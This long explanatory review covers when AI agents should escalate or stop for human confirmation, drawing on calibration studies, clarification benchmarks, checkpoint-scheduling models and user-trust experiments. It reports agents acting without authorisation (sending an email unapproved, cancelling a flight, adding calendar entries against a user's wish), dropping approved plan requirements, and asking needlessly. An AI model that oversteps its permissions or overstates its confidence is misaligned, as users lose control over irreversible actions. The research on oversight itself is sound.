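All of these rules need an estimate of how likely the agent is to be right. If the agent makes the estimate itself, overconfidence lowers the threshold it applies in practice. An agent that overstates its chances by five points will act alone when its actual chance of being right is 94%, even though the threshold should be 99%. On an action it gets right 95% of the time, it would accept an expected loss of $10 to avoid a $2 review. Shaikh concludes that better estimates help more than a cleverer rule for using them.

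DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, decide whether to escalate. They used five datasets of human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved an applicant, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a viewer preferred, and whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

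In most runs, the prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for that type of case, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared cases with different accuracies to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

These thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so the trend line for those last two models stayed above half even at perfect accuracy. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. By the threshold rule, 53% would be right if an error cost about twice as much as a review, and 91% if it cost about eleven times as much. A company that switched between the two GPT-5 models could therefore change its escalation policy without noticing.

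The researchers also removed the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Averages can hide errors in these estimates. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but was up to 38 points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

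The researchers then tried stating the costs in the prompt and letting two of the models reason for longer. Either step alone helped GPT-5-mini but made almost no difference to Qwen3.5-9B, while the two together clearly improved both. In this test the prompt put the accuracy figure back, and an error cost four times as much as escalating, so the right threshold was 75%. The table gives the share of correct choices between acting and escalating:

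| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Costs stated | 75.8% | 63.9% |
| More reasoning | 73.2% | 61.9% |
| Both | 87.1% | 78.8% |

They also trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt and calculating the expected costs. The trained model chose correctly in nearly 100% of cases, including on the film dataset, which it had not seen in training. When the prompt left out the accuracy, that share fell to about 84%, because the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

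Training taught the model to apply the rule, but not to estimate its own accuracy. Even the 84% figure overstates its skill, because at many cost ratios a made-up accuracy estimate still leads to the right decision. If an error costs fifty times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, and a model that assumes it is 80% accurate will usually be right to escalate. At a ratio of four, where the 75% threshold is close to the model's guesses, it chose correctly only 48–68% of the time.

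The models in this experiment are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and they made yes-or-no predictions rather than carrying out tasks with tools. The results show that escalation habits can vary widely between models, but are weak evidence about the agents companies use now.

### Do stronger models know when to ask?

Newer models are much better at noticing that information is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one task, for example, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, which answered only questions about a real gap. In April 2026, four leading models solved 75–89% of the tasks when given all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to work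 out for themselves what to ask.

By early December the scores on the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, were far higher. GPT-5.4 solved 10% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 65%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 38%, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 59% and Claude Fable 5.2 solved 77%. The top model, Muse Wonder 1.0, reached 80%. (The leaderboard's score for Opus 4.6 is well above the 24% in the original paper, so it is safer to compare models within the leaderboard.)

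These scores count a task as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts, and they don't penalise unnecessary questions, so an agent could score well by asking about everything. Trinh and colleagues address this with a separate measure that combines the share of gaps the agent asks about with the share of its questions that concern a real gap. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking fifty questions scores only 14.5% on it. When they trained a mid-sized model to do better on a version of this measure, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. The gains carried over between programming and database work, so this kind of judgement can be taught.

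Every task in HiL-Bench requires the agent to ask a question, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent knows when to carry on without asking. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both abilities using 263 tasks, each in two versions. The agent should complete one version, while the other has a single change that should make it refuse or ask. A pair counts as correct only if the agent handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always stops gets no pairs right.

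The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models handled 81% of the tasks they should complete but only 59% of those where they should stop. They were better at detecting a missing tool than a contradiction between two sources. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions were contradictory.

Under the threshold rule, an agent should be more cautious when an error would do more damage, but Liu and colleagues found little sign that models do this. On the task versions where they should have stopped, the models declined 63% of tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 62% of tasks that only asked for information. This comparison is a rough test of stakes, since a wrong report can do more harm than a wrong email. The newest models tested were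 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Progress on HiL-Bench suggests that later models may also do better at adjusting their caution to the stakes.

Agents also seldom ask for rules they will need later, although such questions can be especially valuable. If one $2 answer settles the next twenty cases, each with a possible $200 error, asking is worthwhile unless the agent is at least 99.95% likely to be right. In *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), leading models solved 15–24% of later tasks that depended on such a rule, compared with 83–97% when they were given the rule. Forcing the models to ask one question per session made them ask more questions, but did not improve their choice of questions.

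The evidence on confidence is less encouraging. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents with models up to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, distinguishes calibration from discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and it discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it will solve than on those it will fail. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always gives its confidence as 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone choose which tasks to escalate. The tracker shows that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has not improved consistently and has sometimes got worse.

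Other recent tests still find plenty of overconfidence. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of solving a command-line task before starting, and all overestimated it, by 13 to 41 percentage points. Even a 13-point error is too large for a rule that has to tell 94% from 99%. *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) tested eight models on tasks in physical or simulated surroundings and found that their confidence generally exceeded their accuracy.

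Not every model is overconfident, though. In a small chart-reading test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), Claude Fable 5 reported an average confidence of 89% and got 97% of answers right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 98% and got 84% right.

An agent's confidence partway through a long task is also a poor guide to whether it will succeed, which matters for where to place checkpoints. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models research difficult questions online and report their confidence at every step. When a successful run was compared with a failed one, both picked at random, the successful run had the higher final confidence about 85% of the time. Halfway through, the figure was at most 60%, where chance would give 50%. The agents often switched from one line of search to another, so their early confidence was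 about an approach they later gave up.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but must be recalibrated before it can be read as a probability. A company can use its own records to correct some of the error. If the agent was right in only 80% of past cases where it stated 95% confidence, the company should use 80% in the threshold rule.

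A simpler approach is to use the agent's measured accuracy on each type of case instead of its confidence. The refund agent in the earlier example is right on 99% of damaged-parcel claims and 80% of warranty disputes. If a review costs €2 and an average error costs €30, review is worthwhile when accuracy is below about 93%. The agent should therefore pay parcel claims without review and send every warranty dispute to the returns manager. If 20 of the 200 daily claims are warranty disputes, reviewing them costs €40 and prevents four errors that would cost €120. Reviewing the other 180 claims would cost €360 and prevent about two more errors, saving €54.

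## Where in a long task should an agent stop for confirmation?

The refund agent's claims are independent, so the shop can apply the threshold rule to each type of claim. But in a long task, later steps depend on earlier ones. If an agent planning a trip picks the wrong date in its second step, it will then book the hotel, taxi and restaurant for the wrong time too. A person who checks every step catches the error at once but might as well do the booking herself. If she checks only at the end, the agent may have to redo almost everything.

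In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the placement of confirmation stops as a scheduling problem. They look for the set of checks that lets a person and an agent finish the task correctly in the least time.

### How people check an agent's work

In an initial study, eight people supervised existing agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. They checked every step of the first task and only the end result of the other four.

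Most users first confirmed the result by comparing the final screenshot with their request. If it was wrong, they diagnosed the problem by reading the agent's history from the beginning until they found the first bad step. They then told the agent how to correct that step, and it redid the work from there. Of the 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. Diagnosis could be awkward because the agent's log was sometimes wrong. In one trip, the log recorded a click on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July.

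Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. One agent let people take over at any time, but six said they were still unsure when to look.

Some cases didn't fit the pattern. Two people who knew Overcooked well skipped straight to the key moments, and in two trials people fixed the finished file themselves. With hotels, it was sometimes unclear what counted as an error, such as when the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. Zhou and colleagues leave such cases out of their model. They assume that every result is either right or wrong, that people read forward from the last step they confirmed, and that one error spoils all later steps.

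### The time formula

Suppose a person has confirmed the work up to step i and the agent will next stop after step j. If every step takes equally long to check and redo, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + the sum, for each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [D × (m − i) + K + R × (j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

Confirming the work at a stop takes time C. If there is no error, the agent continues from step j, and V(j) is the shortest expected time from there to the end. If the first error is at step m, the person inspects each step up to m, which takes D per step, and spends K explaining the correction. The agent then redoes steps m to j, which takes R per step. The redone steps may contain new errors, so only the work before m counts as confirmed, and the shortest expected time to the end is V(m − 1).

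If each step is right with probability p, the probability of no error is p^(j − i), and the probability that the first error is at step m is p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p). The formula omits the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule. K doesn't affect the choice of schedule either, because someone has to correct every error no matter when it is found.

V(j) depends on where the later stops are, so the calculation starts at the end of the task and works backwards. The task always ends with a check, so with one step left the only option is to stop after that step. With two steps left, the agent can stop after the next step or after both, and the answer for one step is enough to compare these options. A program repeats this back to the start and records the best next stop from every point.

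### A two-step example

Suppose confirming takes 1 unit of time, diagnosing takes 1 unit per step, redoing takes 5 units per step, and the agent gets each step right 70% of the time. Leave out K. With one step left,

V(1) = 1 + 0.3 × (1 + 5 + V(1)), so V(1) = 4.0

If the agent also stops after step one, the total is

T = 1 + 0.7 × 4.0 + 0.3 × (1 + 5 + T), so T = 8.0

If it stops only at the end, an error in step one means redoing both steps. There is also a 21% chance that step one is right and step two is wrong:

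T = 1 + 0.3 × (1 + 10 + T) + 0.21 × (2 + 5 + 4.0), so T = 9.4

The extra stop therefore saves 1.4 units. A more accurate agent reverses the result:

| Accuracy per step | Stop after step one and at the end | Stop only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| 90% | 3.56 | 3.21 |
| 99% | 2.14 | 1.20 |

The two schedules take equally long at an accuracy of about 85%. The result also depends on whether the person has to break off other work to confirm. If that makes each confirmation take 3 units instead of 1, stopping only at the end is faster even at 70% accuracy, taking 13.2 units where the other schedule takes 13.7.

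### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent in three kinds of task. Shopping had 8 steps with an assumed accuracy of 87.5% per step, image editing had 12 steps at 91%, and Overcooked had 16 steps at 93%. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the schedule's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end, with the error in the same place both times.

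Intermediate checks cut the average task time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.54%. The saving was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. The saving also depended heavily on where the error was. Tasks with an early error took about 29% less time, tasks with an error in the middle took about 2% less, and tasks with a late error took 4.5% more. With a late error the agent has little to redo, so the earlier checks mostly add time.

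The agent's running time made up 78% of the total, and the largest saving came from redoing less work. Someone who has to wait would value that saving more than someone who can do other work in the meantime. Each confirmation also took 38% less time on average, because people had fewer steps to consider.

The 13.54% probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because every task in the comparison contained an error. (Each person also did one error-free task, so that they wouldn't always expect an error.) At the assumed accuracies, an agent would complete about a third of tasks without error, and intermediate checks can only slow those down. If the checks add about 12 seconds to each, roughly what they added to tasks with late errors, the average saving falls from 36 seconds to about 20.

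Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow, but supervising the agent was their only job, so there was little to disrupt. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes. Six tasks at the reported average would take about 25 minutes, so the reported times probably include some agent running time that participants didn't sit through. The returns manager who loses her place in the monthly accounts when a check interrupts her might answer differently, especially after a few weeks.

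The experiment compared the model's schedule only with a single check at the end. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues also compared it with checks placed at random, at various average frequencies. All three kinds of task took only slightly longer with random checks at the best frequency than with the model's schedule. So when steps are about equally reliable, a company can get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks, without calculating exactly where to put them.

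The formula also assumes that a person who checks the work will notice if it is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge answers that a web-browsing agent had found. When shown the agent's ordinary history, the participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers. When shown a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they again accepted 11 of 24, and felt more confident about them. Missing an error at an intermediate check can do more harm than having no check, because at the next stop the person starts looking after the step she has already confirmed, and so searches in the wrong place.

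### What changes as agents become more reliable

Zhou and colleagues chose accuracies that match benchmarks where agents completed only about 30% of multi-step tasks. Many agents are now far more reliable. In the model, a 16-step image-editing task has a check after nearly every step when accuracy is 70% or below. The number of checks falls quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the check at the end remains.

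Longer tasks still need intermediate checks, however. If errors are rare, a stretch of n steps between stops costs one confirmation, plus a chance of about n × q that somebody must diagnose and redo about half of it, where q is the chance of an error per step. The cost per step is then lowest when n is about

√(2C ÷ (q × (D + R)))

Zhou and colleagues' simulation of image editing uses 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to diagnose a step and 10 to redo one. With these times, the best spacing is:

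| Errors per step | Steps between stops | Stops in a 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12 | about 80 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39 | about 25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 124 | about 8 |

When errors become ten times rarer, the stops move only about three times as far apart. If companies then give their agents tasks ten times as long, each task will need about three times as many stops. This calculation assumes the agent never notices its own mistakes. A programming agent that runs tests and fixes what fails would need fewer stops.

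Reliability also varies within a task. In another simulation, Zhou and colleagues set the accuracy at 90% for the first five steps, 75% for the next four and 95% for the last seven. The best schedule had more of its checks in the 75% stretch. A company whose agent is good at finding products but often fails at payment forms should therefore concentrate its checks around the forms.

The position of a check also matters when software does the checking. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested a chain of AI agents that pass a report from one to the next. With automatic checks after every handoff, 16.2% of the false figures planted in the reports survived, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 60.7% with none. The comparison is tilted towards early checks, because nobody could correct the errors that the final check detected. Average quality was lower with checks after every handoff,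 at 3.93 out of 5 against 4.44, partly because agents sometimes removed a false figure without inserting the right one.

### Actions the agent cannot redo

The time formula works only when the agent can fix errors by repeating the work, which it can't do after irreversible actions such as sending an email or making a payment. In the kettle recall described earlier, the formula would give an agent with 99% accuracy per step only one check, after the money had gone. If an error in the list of orders would send €6,000 to the wrong people and a check costs €2, the threshold rule requires a check unless the list is at least 99.97% likely to be right. The best place for that check is just before the payments, where it can also catch errors from all the earlier steps.

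Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions of their model include mandatory stops for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which covers regulated industries, recommends fixed checkpoints for steps that an organisation knows in advance will need review, regardless of what the agent produces. It recommends escalation when the need for review depends on the output.

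*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, handles files and stops for approval before certain actions. Developers label each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. The agent always asks before uploading a file and never before scrolling. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a language model judges whether each click needs approval.

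In a study with 12 users, several wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which is easy to undo. Three also found it excessive to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. Whether such stops increase trust in an agent is a separate question from whether they prevent losses.

### Approving the plan first

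An agent could stop for confirmation before it starts work, because early errors waste the most time. It writes a plan and waits for a person to accept it, so a wrong plan can be fixed before there is any work to redo. Magentic-UI has an "Accept Plan" button for this, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex have similar plan modes. Zhou and colleagues also recommend this check, since early errors often happen because the person and the agent understood the goal differently.

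In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) tested how much a better display of the plan helps. Their tool shows the assumptions and decisions behind a coding agent's plan and lets developers comment on each. Sixteen developers planned one new feature with it and another with the plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Reviewing and revising the plan took 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 with the ordinary plan mode. Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan, rating their willingness 3.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.4 for the ordinary plan. But they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan.

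Agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help. They followed 31 of the 33 assessable requests that developers had added to the Waypoint plans, such as showing how many days remain before the app deletes a discarded item. For the ordinary plans, they followed 11 of 18. Most of the requests they dropped concerned testing and verification. So agents can follow an approved plan quite closely, but approval doesn't guarantee that they will.

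It is less clear that approval improved the features themselves. All 32 passed every test of the required behaviour, but so did another 16 that agents built without a plan. The tests had gaps, since one feature passed without its planned web and mobile interface. Even so, when the agent is capable and the request is clear, the main benefit of reviewing a plan may be the chance to add requirements that the request left out. The extra ten minutes with Waypoint save time only if they prevent more than ten minutes of later work. The agents also took longer to carry out the Waypoint plans (21.7 minutes compared with 15.0).

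Plans can also mislead the people who approve them. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an earlier generation of agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. People who could edit the plan and step in during the work fixed some errors, but their trust did not match the results any better, probably because wrong plans looked plausible. On some tasks, their edits made the plan worse. Five of the ten software practitioners interviewed by Felder and colleagues had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the change or inspect the result later.

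Mozannar and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they tested Magentic-UI with a simulated user, a language model that had a written solution method for each task. With the simulated user's help, Magentic-UI solved 52% of a set of difficult questions instead of 30%, although it interrupted the user for help in only 10% of tasks. The simulated user gave feedback on the plans, but it also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better plans.

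### Checkpoints that adapt

Agents' reliability changes with each new model, website or type of task, so a fixed schedule of checks soon becomes outdated. Zhou and colleagues propose updating the accuracy estimate for each step as results come in. For example, a company might start with a benchmark figure of 90% and count it as nine successes in ten attempts. After 40 more successes in a row, the estimate rises to 49 out of 50, or 98%, and checks become less frequent. A failure makes them more frequent again. Their experiment used fixed accuracies, so it did not test this updating method.

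*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) adapts the checks to the developer instead. In the paper's survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and 2 wanted them only for something risky or unexpected. The coding agent, also called Hedwig, learns from what a developer has approved, rejected and corrected. It scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, earlier rejections and whether it affects security. In the paper's demonstration, an action scoring above 0.90 goes ahead silently, one between 0.20 and 0.90 goes ahead but appears in a list for later review, and one below 0.20 stops for approval. Hard constraints, such as a ban on editing certain files, apply whatever the score.

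The test of Hedwig used invented approval histories for a cautious and a permissive developer, on two small programming tasks with 11 file changes in total. A language model judged that the cautious developer would want four check-ins and the permissive one none. Hedwig stopped six times for the cautious developer, including at all four of those points, and four times for the permissive one. Claude Code, which had the same preferences as written instructions, stopped twice for the cautious developer and never for the permissive one. It missed two changes that the cautious developer's instructions had explicitly told it to ask about. Hedwig was therefore safer for the cautious developer but more annoying for the permissive one. Each condition ran only once and no real developers took part, so the test shows that the idea can work, but not how well.

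A system that learns when to check in only from users' preferences can check too little on tasks where it is unreliable. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, many participants thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few checks, although agents often failed at it. Hedwig also doesn't yet account for whether a change can be reversed, so a long run of approvals could reduce the checks on actions that are hard to undo, unless a hard constraint covers them. Shukla and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using Zhou and colleagues' model to decide when to stop and Hedwig's policy to reflect what the developer wants to see.

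Both approaches also depend on how carefully people answer. If a developer approves changes without reading them, Hedwig will treat those approvals as reasons to ask less often, and undetected errors will count as successes in Zhou and colleagues' estimates. Hedwig is designed to allow for this by recording how carefully a developer reviews each change. A company that audits a random sample of approvals could use only the audited steps to update its accuracy estimates.

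## Does an agent that visibly stops and asks gain or lose trust?

People can object to an agent acting without permission even when it does the job well. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task the students rated, from 1 to 5, how well it had gone, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting:

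| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and this was the only task where students' wish to approve the agent's action exceeded their trust in it. The researchers had classed the submission check as the higher-stakes task, since handing in the wrong file could lose a student marks. But in that task the agent only named a file, which the student could check before submitting anything, whereas the email had already reached someone else and couldn't be taken back.

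The students also described what was most confusing or risky about each task. For the email task, all 20 mentioned the missing confirmation and 18 wanted a preview, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written but still expected it to stop first, in case they wanted to add or remove something.

Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it went ahead without authorisation. This is different from thinking the email is badly written or being unable to work out what the agent did. A milder version appeared in the planning task, where OpenClaw surprised 8 students by saving the schedule as a file without telling them. They minded not being told more than they minded the file, so a one-line notice might have been enough.

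OpenClaw never asked first in this study, so the results show that the students wanted the agent to ask, but not that asking would have raised their trust. Asking people for the riskiest aspect of a task also encourages them to name one. The email task got the lowest success rating, so poorer work may explain part of the drop in trust. It was also always the second task, and the first in which students saw the agent contact someone else. Their trust returned to 3.95 on the next task. Other users might object more strongly, because computer science students are probably more comfortable with agents than most people, and these students knew that the email went to a test account.

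### Asking always, sometimes or never

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared agents that ask with agents that don't. The 450 US participants supplied real personal information, including things they did not want colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then spoke for each person in a simulated group chat about work or a family trip. One version needed approval for every message. Another stopped only when a second AI model detected sensitive information in a message. The third never stopped, and people could only watch. The researchers also varied how much of the personal information the agent could use.

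People trusted the agent that asked for approval only on risky messages more than the one that always asked, by 0.49 points on the study's scale, and they worried less about privacy. In this experiment, always asking brought no measurable gain in trust over never asking. Selective asking helped most when the agent had full access to people's information, which is when it could do the most harm.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain in trust to a feeling of control. People felt more in control when the agent asked selectively, even though they decided on fewer messages. They may also have paid better attention, since 68% correctly identified whether the agent had leaked something sensitive, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who only watched. But each group had about 150 people, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Selective asking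 also didn't make people significantly more willing to use the agent.

Selective asking only works if the agent recognises which cases are risky. The detector missed 61 of about 376 sensitive messages and raised only 3 unnecessary warnings. People whom the agent failed to warn trusted it 0.58 points less than people who had no missed warnings, a loss slightly larger than the trust gained from selective asking. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not assign the misses at random. Unnecessary warnings were too rare to show any consistent effect.

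How much an agent should ask also depends on what the user has already said. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), 30 people read logs of an agent working for a user over a simulated week. The agent's work was always correct, but it didn't always respect the user's wishes. In one log, the user insisted on confirming every calendar entry, and the agent asked on Day 2 but added an entry without asking on Day 4. In another, the agent kept asking after the user had told it to go ahead. The readers rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5 on Days 2, 4 and 7.

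Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when the agent went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, but rose by only 1.27 when the change was reversed. In logs where the agent complied, failed to comply and then complied again, trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, although readers rated the last action as highly appropriate (4.71).

Asking needlessly did less damage than acting without permission. Oh and colleagues had readers choose between an agent that respected the user's wishes but left out a detail and one that did complete work but ignored those wishes. When the user had demanded approval, readers chose the first agent 68.3% of the time. When the user had delegated fully, they chose it only 15% of the time, so most preferred complete work even if it came with an unnecessary request for approval. Repeated requests were harder to forgive. One reader wrote of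 an agent told not to seek approval, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice". These readers were all judging accounts of someone else's week, and none of them had to answer the requests.

Having to take part may not make people trust the agent more. In the experiment by He and colleagues described earlier, stated trust did not differ significantly between people who could edit the plan, step in during the work, do both or do neither. Involvement in planning increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and involvement during the work increased effort. The agent got only about half the tasks right, so people who were more involved may have seen more of its mistakes.

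### Clarifying questions and careless acceptance

A clarifying question gives the user a chance to shape the work, so it might be more welcome than an approval request. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested clarifying questions with 180 people who used an AI assistant for decisions such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied, and the other half got a reply straight away. Everyone saw three replies, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

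People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, at 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.9. They also found the questions useful and little effort to answer. But they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each reply, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and were more willing to use it unchanged:

| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| All replies accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
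| Correct replies accepted | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted | 39% | 52% |

The gap between correct and faulty replies was 22 points without questions and 24 with them. So the questions made people more accepting in general, but hardly any better at telling good replies from bad.

The effect was strongest on the topics the assistant had asked about. In one task, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommended an otherwise suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60% of replies with errors on topics the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the error concerned a topic it had not raised. At the refund shop, a customer who has just chosen the larger lamp might overlook that the agent is sending it to her old address.

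Trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the two groups. Yet when Zheng and colleagues asked people directly whether the questions had made them trust the final reply more, 81% agreed. Companies that survey users about their agent's questions could therefore get more favorable results than if they compared trust between groups.

Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the replies took people's answers into account. The experiment can't separate that benefit from the effect of the conversation itself. The researchers also picked the best of three candidate questions for each topic, and participants faced no consequences for a bad choice. An agent that asks worse questions or handles higher-stakes decisions might get a different reaction.

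### When trust and reliance come apart

An agent can also stop to admit that it might be wrong, which tends to lower stated trust but doesn't always change what people do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an AI system to answer questions about research papers, with and without a display that matched its claims to evidence. The display lowered their trust in the AI by 0.44 standard deviations but did not significantly reduce how much they relied on it, possibly because several had little time to edit the answers. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about the risks of using AI for health information lowered trust on every measure but did not change how confident people were in their decisions about whether to rely on it.

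Set beside the experiments on asking, these results show little connection between the two measures:

| Study | What the system did | Stated trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Asked two clarifying questions | No clear change | People accepted more replies unchanged |
| Zhang and colleagues | Asked only about risky messages, instead of all | Rose | No clear change in willingness to use it |
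| *PaperTrail* | Showed the evidence for its claims | Fell | No clear change |
| *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* | Warned about risks | Fell | No clear change in confidence about relying on it |

Only the first and third rows measure what people did with the AI's work. Willingness and confidence are less direct evidence of how people behave. The study of 26 people found no difference, but it may have been too small to detect one.

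Trust and reliance can fall together when a system expresses doubt about a particular answer. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from an AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. A general warning can't help in this way because it doesn't tell people which answer to doubt. The refund agent should therefore say that it can't match the customer's photograph to the product, rather than remind people in every request that AI makes mistakes.

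*Missing Pieces* (2024) gave gig drivers an AI tool whose estimates showed uncertainty in different ways, and followed them over time as they used it at work. The designs did not affect trust and reliance uniformly, and the drivers' trust scores did not significantly predict how much they relied on the tool. A company that wants to know whether stops lead to more delegation should count what people delegate, because trust scores may not predict it.

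### Being passed to a person

For customers, the most visible stop is a chatbot's handoff to a human. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) surveyed 400 people about a recent customer service experience. Chatbots had resolved 34–42% of requests and human staff 79–87%, although people reached a chatbot much faster. Satisfaction averaged 2.2 out of 5 for chatbots and 3.1 for staff. Agents have become far more capable since then, so the success rates are probably out of date.

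The researchers then ran experiments in which people chose how to get a request resolved and actually had to wait. They could queue for a human who always succeeded, or start at once with a chatbot that might fail and send them to the queue. If the queue takes ten minutes and the chatbot takes two but fails half the time, the chatbot route takes 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 minutes on average, so anyone who only wanted to save time would choose it. Participants chose the chatbot less often than this reasoning predicts.

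Kagan and colleagues call this "gatekeeper aversion". It appeared even when they removed every mention of humans and chatbots, which means much of the aversion has nothing to do with AI. People disliked being transferred and not knowing how long the process would take. When waits were long, knowing that the first stage was a chatbot put them off further.

An escalation path that reassures the shop's owner may therefore discourage customers from using the agent at all. People chose the chatbot more often when it told them which requests it could handle, instead of always offering a solution that might be wrong, though this effect was clear only when waits were short. Telling people the average total waiting time helped more consistently. The researchers estimate that such changes could cut staffing costs by up to 19.7% in a moderately busy service. They also suggest giving people faster access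 to staff after a chatbot fails.

The timing of the offer matters too. According to *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury*, the Queensland University of Technology's account of its research, customers were more likely to become aggressive if the chatbot failed before they learned that a person could help. Customers who felt highly involved in the service instead reacted worse to an early offer, perhaps because it showed that the company had staff available but had chosen not to start with them. For most refund customers, though, the agent should probably explain in its first message that a person decides on claims above €100 and answers within two hours.

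### Why a stop can raise or lower trust

A stop can show that the agent leaves a decision to the person who should make it. The student who had ordered the email sent wanted a last look mainly to keep control of what went out in their name. Similarly, in an older experiment with a robot tutor, *Does It Affect You?* (2022), students trusted the robot more when it stayed quiet, gave a notification or made a suggestion than when it intervened unasked.

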